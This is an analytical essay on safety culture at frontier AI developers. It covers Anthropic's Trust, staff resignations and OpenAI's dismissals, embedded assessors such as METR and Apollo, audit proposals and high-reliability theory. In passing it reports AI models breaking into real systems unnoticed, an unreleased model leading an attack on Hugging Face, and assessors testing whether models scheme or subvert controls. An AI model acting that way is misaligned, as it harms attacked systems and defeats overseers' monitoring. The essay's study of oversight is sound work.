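Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that Anthropic's governance is untested. The argument has some force because the best-known test of such a structure went badly. In November 2023, OpenAI's independent directors tried to remove Altman as chief executive. By Salib's account, they said they did not trust him to candidly share information relevant to safety. On paper, the nonprofit board controlled the company and could fire its chief executive, so anyone reading OpenAI's documents a month earlier would have concluded that the board had the final say. But Altman stayed, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

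In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) objected that Anthropic had not published the details of the Trust and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. He added that the company had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported, as Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing, that a supermajority of its investors can terminate the Trust. A listing could bring in shareholders who care less about the mission than the early investors did.

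After the crisis at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made it "much harder for something like that to happen". This reassures customers who fear that the company might collapse over a weekend, but it doesn't answer the critics. One reason such a crisis is less likely at Anthropic is that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, which is the weakness the critics point to.

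The Trust has used some of its powers. It appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board, according to an announcement that Stein-Perlman quotes. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also needed the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither is much of a test of the Trust's power, because there is no sign that management objected to Kreps, and the approval requirement rests on a policy that the board only has to consult the Trust before changing. However, directors chosen by the Trust would vote on any such change, which makes the power over reviewers less fragile.

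The same objection applies to OpenAI, Achiam's employer. The board that acted in 2023 failed, and there seems to be no public case of the newer safety committee delaying a launch against executives' wishes. If unused authority doesn't count, neither company has shown that anyone outside its management can stop a training run or a release. OpenAI made the more expensive public pause, but its managers seem to have ordered it.

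A board that has never overruled management may lack the power to do so, or it may have had no reason to because management was careful. Its record alone doesn't show which is true. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, argued that few boards are very effective and that outsiders can rarely tell which ones are. He therefore thought people should expect such structures to be mediocre until they see a good deal of evidence, even if that evidence is hard for a company to provide. This seems right for AI companies in particular, because the first serious test could come during an emergency that leaves no time to fix a structure that fails.

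Developers can test who is able to stop a training run or a release without waiting for an emergency. Oil platforms test their emergency shutdown systems when there is no fire, and a developer could similarly let its safety officer halt a real training run for a day, unannounced, and see who tries to restart it. Anthropic's Trust could run an even easier test, since it can request an outside review of any Risk Report. If it requested a public review when executives would rather not have one, outsiders would learn whether the review went ahead.

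## Testimony from staff

Employees can see how managers react when someone brings them a problem, which outsiders mostly can't. Based on Westrum's types, we would expect managers to punish the employee at the pathological stage, politely do nothing at the calculative stage, and welcome the report at the generative stage. At the reactive stage, we would expect them to take a warning seriously mainly after an accident has proved it right.

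The amount of public criticism from staff is a poor guide to a developer's maturity stage. Staff may be quiet because managers fix the problems they report, or because they are afraid to speak. Those who do speak out may have been ignored internally, or may trust that they won't be punished for it.

### The main statements

*Public statements by staff about safety at AI developers.*

| Date | Who | Claim |
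|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, on resigning | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety culture |
| July 2025 | Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic | xAI was irresponsible to release Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests |
| 8 Sept. 2026 | Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, on resigning from Anthropic | Neither company is acting responsibly |
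| 11 Sept. 2026 | Joe Benton, formerly on Anthropic's safety team | Every frontier company underinvests in safety |
| Oct. 2026 | David Robinson, on resigning from OpenAI | Trial and error guarantees periodic failures |
| 8 Oct. 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after OpenAI dismissed them | The dismissals make colleagues afraid to speak |
| 24 Nov. 2026 | Unnamed sources | Many staff doubt that the strongest models can be released safely |

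Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed for some time with its leaders about priorities. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which might make his criticism less reliable, but his complaint about computing power was specific. His statement describes OpenAI in 2024, so it would be a mistake to use it to assign the company a maturity stage now.

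The criticism of xAI came entirely from competitors' staff. Barak called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Marks called the release of Grok 4 "reckless", while conceding that other developers' release practices also had problems. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card the following month. The critics' interests matter little here because anyone could check whether a model card existed. Their statements are hardly inside testimony, since they concerned something public and a researcher at OpenAI knows no more than other outsiders about how xAI's managers treat bad news.

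Coxon's resignation got far more attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at the two companies and said that both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he wasn't a safety researcher arguing for his own team's budget. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Giving up that money makes it likely that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that his claims were correct.

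Anthropic's response was unusual. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) objects in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. The objection is fair, because agreeing with a critic is much easier than changing course. Still, a pathological company would not have let its head of alignment science endorse a man who had just accused it of gambling with people's lives.

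Benton left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building. He says they feel trapped because less conscientious people may take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

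He was about to join METR, which does the kind of independent assessment he calls for, so he has some stake in the argument. The more serious limitation is that he doesn't describe a manager at Anthropic dismissing a warning. Most of what he and Coxon say concerns the danger of the technology and the direction of the industry. A researcher could believe all of it while working for managers who listen well. Such worry even resembles Hudson's chronic unease, though in a generative organization that unease changes what people do.

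### Open letters and collective pressure

Staff have also acted in groups. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call to slow development so that safety could catch up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni counted 394 OpenAI employees among them. By September, some current OpenAI employees were criticising the company on X under their own names, so staff there had apparently become less afraid to speak, at least for a time.

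Some of this pressure seems to have worked. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers, and the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, belatedly, an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's policy positions are ultimately driven by what it observes of its own technology. Public anger about AI was also growing, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved.

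Even if they achieved a lot, that is weak evidence of a proactive culture, because managers listen to people who are hard to replace. Top researchers are scarce, and Curi notes that pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In a generative organization, a junior engineer on call at a weekend would get the same hearing as a top researcher. The successes Curi describes also concern lobbying and political donations, not decisions to repeat a test or delay a release.

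*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would choose profits over safety.

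OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story. But she describes them as familiar with the internal debates, so they may not all be employees, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. People who talk to reporters also tend to know others who share their worries. The sources' complaint about executives is plausible, but we would expect it almost anywhere, given the usual gap between senior managers and frontline staff. The sources describe a lively argument inside both companies, which counts in the companies' favour, but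 they spoke anonymously, which suggests limits on how openly people there can argue.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, 2026). Korbak, one of the three, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead work on safety cases. All three had been posting about AI risk, and on 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

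Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), their joint letter, says she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. It says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

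OpenAI disputes this account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

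Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to guard information about unreleased models, and an employer can't easily publish the details of a dismissal. But if the researchers' accounts are complete, OpenAI removed people for talking to investigators it had invited, which is close to how managers in Westrum's pathological organizations treat messengers.

Wang's account raises a problem that aviation has dealt with for decades, which is that many people won't report their own mistakes if they expect to be punished. For this reason, American pilots who promptly report their accidental violations to NASA's confidential scheme can usually avoid a penalty. If OpenAI dismissed Wang mainly for an accident she had reported herself, her colleagues have learned not to report their own. They may draw the same lesson even if OpenAI had other grounds, until someone tells them what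 those were.

The effect on the remaining staff therefore depends only partly on who is right. The three write that if conduct considered normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone "is left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI could write clear rules with little effort and without disclosing anything about the dismissals, so whether staff get them is better evidence than the memo. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end outside access. This looks mistaken so far, since the company gave outside assessors longer-term access later in the year.

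### Reporting policies and contracts

Most employees with a concern will never post it on X, so their company's internal channels matter more to them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the whistleblowing policies of seven developers. OpenAI had published its full policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published parts of theirs. xAI had published nothing comparable but answered all 16 of the institute's questions about whistleblowing. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had disclosed nothing.

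OpenAI's lead followed bad publicity about its exit agreements. Until 2024, these agreements barred former employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and it published its policy on raising concerns later that year. Reactive companies improve in this way, though the resulting policy can still be good.

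The questions in Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) suggest what a strong whistleblowing policy would contain. The survey asks whether the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without permission, and whether the policy protects someone who raises a credible safety concern even if no rule was broken. It also asks about deadlines, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and reaching an outcome within 90. Where the survey asks companies to explain why a policy isn't public, Anthropic wrote that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". Fortune (2025) reports that Google became more open about its policy during 2025.

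A developer's willingness to answer the survey doesn't closely reflect its safety culture. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta did the reverse. As of 2025, no major developer published how many reports it received or what came of them, which would be far more informative than its reporting policy.

Meta is an example of how a contract can undermine a policy. Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the US National Labor Relations Board had found some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. It also describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical book. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order not to disparage Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. The dispute wasn't about AI, but an AI researcher at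 Meta who is thinking of speaking out will have heard of it. Of the companies with a public record on this point, Meta looks closest to the pathological stage, although its record covers the whole corporation and may not fairly represent the unit that builds its models.

Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, and the institute knew of no retaliation there as of late 2025. It found none at DeepSeek or Z.ai either, but the absence of retaliation tells us more about Anthropic, whose employees have since criticised the company in front of millions of people. At the two Chinese companies, there is no public dissent for managers to retaliate against.

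California's SB 53 protects some employees who report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious incidents, and it covers reports to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. It might not protect a pretraining researcher who posts a warning on X, as Coxon did. The EU's Code of Practice lists yearly reminders of the whistleblowing policy as one example of a healthy risk culture, but such reminders are close to the minimum a company could do.

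### Staff who defend their companies

Satisfied employees rarely make news, so the public record probably makes these companies look worse than a fair sample of their staff would. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that safety was more of a priority there than critics assumed. He saw many people working on practical risks such as abuse, bioweapons and self-harm, with less attention to theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. As a former employee, he had less reason than most to flatter the company. His account fits the calculative stage fairly well, since it describes serious work on a known list of hazards.

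On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later, but he and his two colleagues still described a company where staff could disagree openly and where managers encouraged them to consult outside experts. Balesni had worked on commitments between companies and discussed them with board members and senior executives. Korbak and colleagues count the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements.

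This praise helps their case, because they argue that they acted within the norms of the time, and more open norms make that argument stronger. But people who have just lost their jobs seldom praise their employer at such length, and OpenAI could easily deny the details about access to the board if they were false. Their account makes it more likely that OpenAI had some proactive habits before October.

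Defences from current employees deserve the same scrutiny as attacks from former ones. Most current employees hold equity, which a safety scandal could make less valuable, but they also know things that someone who left a year ago doesn't. The memo by OpenAI's research leader is weaker evidence than either, because the company released it during a dispute.

### Telling free speech from failure

Public dissent is easier to interpret once we look at what happened before and after it.

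*Questions for interpreting dissent. Original criteria based on Westrum's types, not a validated test.*

| Question | Sign of a failing culture | Sign of an open culture |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the concern go first? | To the press, after managers ignored it | To managers who could act |
| What happened to the person? | They lost their job or influence | They kept both |
| What changed? | Leaders expressed sympathy | Someone changed a test, a schedule or a rule |
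| Who speaks? | Leavers, anonymous sources and stars | Current staff at all levels, by name |

Anthropic does well on the second question, since colleagues endorsed Coxon publicly and no reports of punishment have followed. On the third, it can cite the delayed pretraining run, but it hasn't said whether a staff complaint contributed to the delay. Managers who agree with critics but mostly continue as before are tolerating the messenger, as Westrum's bureaucratic managers do. This evidence puts Anthropic at the upper end of the calculative stage, and a few documented cases of a junior employee's objection changing a plan would move it higher.

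Through September 2026, OpenAI's staff criticised the company by name and apparently influenced its lobbying, so it seems to have done more than tolerate them. The dismissals then made the second question hard to answer, and the answer may get worse if people who would have spoken in September now stay silent. If OpenAI's staff criticise it less in public this winter, managers may have dealt with their concerns, or staff may have taken the dismissals as a warning.

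For both companies, the first question is nearly impossible to answer from outside. Leike described a long disagreement with his managers before he left, but Coxon's posts and Benton's essay focus on the danger itself. The people best placed to answer it raised a concern, got a reply they accepted and went back to work. Because they have no reason to write a resignation letter, an outsider would probably hear from them only through a confidential survey of the whole staff.

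## Assessors working inside the companies

In nuclear power and aviation, assessors can confidentially ask a whole workforce how managers treat bad news, and can watch people work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. These assessors see far more than earlier outsiders did, but they mostly study AI models, and the companies control some of what they can publish.

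### How nuclear power and aviation assess culture

The International Atomic Energy Agency's method for assessing safety culture at nuclear plants combines a staff survey, interviews, group discussions, observation of meetings and daily work, and a review of internal documents. The assessors promise confidentiality because operators will say little if they expect a manager to read the transcript. They analyse each kind of evidence separately, then look for themes that appear in several of them. They describe the culture before comparing it with the agency's standards. Keeping these steps separate makes assessors less likely to find only the faults they expected. Finally, they discuss the results with the staff, who can point out what the assessors misunderstood.

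A survey is more useful if researchers have validated it, which means checking that its questions measure what they are supposed to. Aviation also has a well-developed method of observation called the line operations safety audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the hazards the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it deals with them. Pilots take part voluntarily, and the airline can't use the observations to discipline them.

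Much of the value comes from comparing the sources. At a hypothetical AI company, policy lets any engineer stop a test, and 90% of engineers say in the survey that they would do so if they saw something strange. In interviews, several remember a colleague who stopped a test and then spent a week defending the decision. An assessor at a planning meeting notices that managers only ask when the tests will finish, and finds in the logs that nobody has stopped a test in the past 18 months. The policy and the survey alone would suggest a proactive culture, but the interviews, the meeting and the logs suggest a calculative one.

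The best-known outside reports on AI developers don't attempt this kind of assessment, although a company may have commissioned one privately. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outsiders mostly checked particular capabilities, safeguards and security certifications. They found "little evidence" that these checks covered company-wide governance or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

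### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest thing to a culture assessment now. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto publication.

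Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can follow decisions about building and deploying models, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In principle, this access covers much of what a culture assessor would want.

METR's first major study from this closer relationship was on a different subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

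The study produced one finding relevant to culture, because METR could compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

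The difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

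This evidence is mixed. Anthropic's staff wrote down an inconvenient doubt and showed it to an outsider, which managers in a pathological or even a mediocre calculative culture might have discouraged. But the public sentence omitted the doubt, which made the wording more comfortable for Anthropic. The public statement was defensible given the central estimate, though a reader who had only the public report would have thought the company was more confident than it was.

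Anthropic's redactions limit how far outsiders can check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

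### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit that researches model behaviour.

*Embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, from the companies' and assessors' announcements and press reports.*

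| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access to models and internal tools | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing and internal use | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
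| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by looking inside models | Goodfire will publish some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

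Sam Altman had pledged in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge and look like a retreat from it, but hopes they will be a step towards fuller access. Mowshowitz still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and the assessors are credible.

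Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a few models, selected internal tests, many records of earlier runs and the company's safety arguments. OpenAI must approve each team member and any request for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organizations plan to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.

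The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. The public might not hear about a similar model from Transluce until OpenAI released it. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Bad news can therefore reach the committee without going through management, which is valuable if the committee acts on it.

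The four assignments concern models, tests and monitoring more than managers. Apollo Research's assignment may come closest to a study of culture. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what the six will see, which includes behaviour that monitors flagged and records of interventions in training. Such records could show what staff did after an alert, even though Apollo is studying what the model did.

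Companies can also learn from narrower exercises. In October, METR reported that testers from METR and Redwood Research had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI widened its coverage. METR had tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and security in March, before either company's break-ins became public, so Anthropic had invited that scrutiny without being prompted by an accident. Even so, Claude models began breaking into real systems in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. An outside test of one part of a company's monitoring gives little evidence about the rest.

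### What assessors can publish about conversations

The restriction that matters most for judging culture is on publishing what employees tell the assessors. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning because a deadline was close, and nobody had written anything down, Apollo could publish the account only if OpenAI confirmed it.

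Such a rule is sensible because an employee may misremember a conversation or know only part of it, and a published mistake is hard to correct. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. But nuclear assessors rely heavily on what many employees tell them in confidence, without needing the plant's management to confirm each complaint. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to attest to criticism of its own managers.

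Employees may also say less after October's dismissals. The researchers linked the dismissals partly to their contacts with outside safety organizations, though OpenAI disputes their account. An engineer who has read that account may want to know exactly what is allowed before talking informally with someone from Apollo.

### Whether the assessors are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

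The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end METR's access, although that would be embarrassing after such a public promise. The concern about social ties is also reasonable, but it is hard to find people who understand frontier AI and don't know anyone who builds it.

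METR is less financially dependent on Anthropic than Accenture is. It relies on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. For the acceleration study, it took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic for a fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it would have a lot to lose from a quarrel, because the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

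Independence doesn't help much if assessors lack good methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before settled ways exist to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so the worry doesn't come from opposition to inspections. The problem is less severe for safety culture. Many of the available surveys are poorly validated, but assessors have decades of practice at finding out whether people report problems and whether managers respond.

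### Proposals for outside and internal audit

The most ambitious proposal for outside scrutiny is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

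- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and a view of risks across the company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

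These levels rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not the company's stage of safety culture. For example, an excellent audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is at the reactive stage. METR's access at Anthropic seems to be approaching AAL-2, while Transluce's narrower pilot is closer to AAL-1, though neither organization has rated its work this way.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors examine how companies make safety decisions, use models internally and divide computing power between teams. With that access, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team got the 20% of computing power it was promised. Outsiders had to rely on a resignation post. They include safety culture among the slower-changing subjects that need periodic deep assessment, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. They also call for standard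 terms, which each assessor now negotiates separately, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Gomez and colleagues propose a permanent internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team could examine models, the systems around them, and governance, including release decisions, escalation and the power to override safety advice. They favour having a chief audit executive, employed by the company, who brings in outside specialists. The executive's team would know the company well and could handle its most sensitive information, while the specialists would add expertise and some independence.

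It is difficult to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover more than three releases. They think governance audits stay accurate for longer because governance changes infrequently. That assumption looks optimistic for these companies, since Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams.

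An internal auditor would still be an employee. The auditor's main advantage over an embedded outsider is being at the company all year, including the week before a release, when the company's priorities are easiest to see. The board would learn a lot from such an auditor, though the findings might not reach the public.

### What inside access could add

An embedded assessor could collect the private evidence that best distinguishes a calculative culture from a proactive one. For example, the assessor could choose 20 past alerts at random and trace each one to see who heard about it, how long they took and whether anyone looked for the same problem elsewhere. A company could hardly prepare for this, because the records would already exist.

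But an assessor can only do this if the agreement allows it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the outside team to questions about the models. A company that approves the subject of every assessment can keep its managers' decisions out of all of them without redacting anything. It can also choose the timing, and a six-week visit may fall in a quiet period. People who make a controversial decision may also discuss it in person rather than leave a record.

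Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, a company's procedures, controls and norms matter as much as its model. If so, some assessments should cover those norms. The assignments announced at OpenAI don't include a confidential survey of all staff, which would be the cheapest first step. Either company could let an outside team run one and publish the results by department and seniority, leaving out any group so small that its members could be identified. The answers would contain few technical secrets, so the company would have little reason to redact them.

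## Whether research on an unproven technology can be run as a high-reliability operation

An assessor who surveys an AI company's staff needs a standard to compare the answers with. Hudson equates the generative stage, the highest on the ladder, with high-reliability organizations. Brundage and colleagues do much the same when they advise auditors to ask whether a company looks for "latent pathogens" and "error traps" before these cause incidents. But the researchers who described high reliability studied people operating machines they understood well, while AI developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. If that difference rules out high reliability, no AI developer could reach the generative stage, even one without competitors.

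### What researchers found on carriers, in air traffic control and at nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) recounts that Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded partly by studying organizations that seemed to avoid such accidents. Their early work covered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants.

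La Porte, a political scientist, summarized the findings in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). During routine work, rank determines who gives orders. When the pace rises, the people most skilled at the task take charge without waiting for permission, and those who outrank them help. Crews also rehearse a separate set of roles for emergencies. People get credit for reporting errors, including their own, because an error reported at once may do no harm.

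La Porte found that high-reliability organizations value production as much as safety, so an AI company wouldn't have to stop building models to qualify. He also says outsiders play a large part in keeping standards high. At each American nuclear plant, two or three resident government inspectors had nearly complete access to information and meetings. Nuclear engineering officers on carriers reported problems to an office in Washington as well as to their captain.

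In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research on high-reliability organisations into five habits, which Dietterich lists. People in these organisations are preoccupied with failure, and take a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations. A small group always knows what state the system is in. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

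The evidence for this list is weaker than its reputation suggests. La Porte warns that it comes mainly from three types of organization, with a few cases of each, and that nobody knows how many high-reliability organizations exist. The researchers also chose organizations with good records, so they could not tell whether less reliable ones shared some of their habits.

### Which conditions an AI lab can meet

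High-reliability organizations combine these habits with thorough technical knowledge of what they operate. La Porte was interested in work where people can't rely on trial and error, because "the next error may be your last trial".

*Conditions for high reliability, compared with frontier AI research. Original comparison, based on La Porte's account.*

| Condition | Organizations in the studies | Frontier AI research |
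|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Operators know it thoroughly | Developers discover many abilities by testing, and tests can miss some |
| Knowledge of the hazards | Mostly familiar, such as a collision or a reactor accident | Partly listed; some appear unexpectedly |
| Trial and error | Too dangerous to rely on in live operations | The normal way to make progress |
| Repetition | Many similar operations | A few major models a year, each different |
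| Agreement that failure is serious | Strong, inside and outside | Disputed between companies |
| Credit for reporting errors | Common, even for one's own | Possible, but the record is mixed |
| Outside inspectors | Present, with wide access | Recent, on terms the companies negotiate |

A lab could start rewarding people for reporting errors and give inspectors wide access this year, but it can't just decide to understand its models. Understanding them is one of the aims of the research.

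A high-reliability operation can still use trial and error where mistakes do little harm. Aircraft carrier crews make mistakes in drills, and AI researchers can make them with small models that couldn't hurt anyone. Trial and error becomes a problem when an experiment is more dangerous than the staff realize, as OpenAI found with the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

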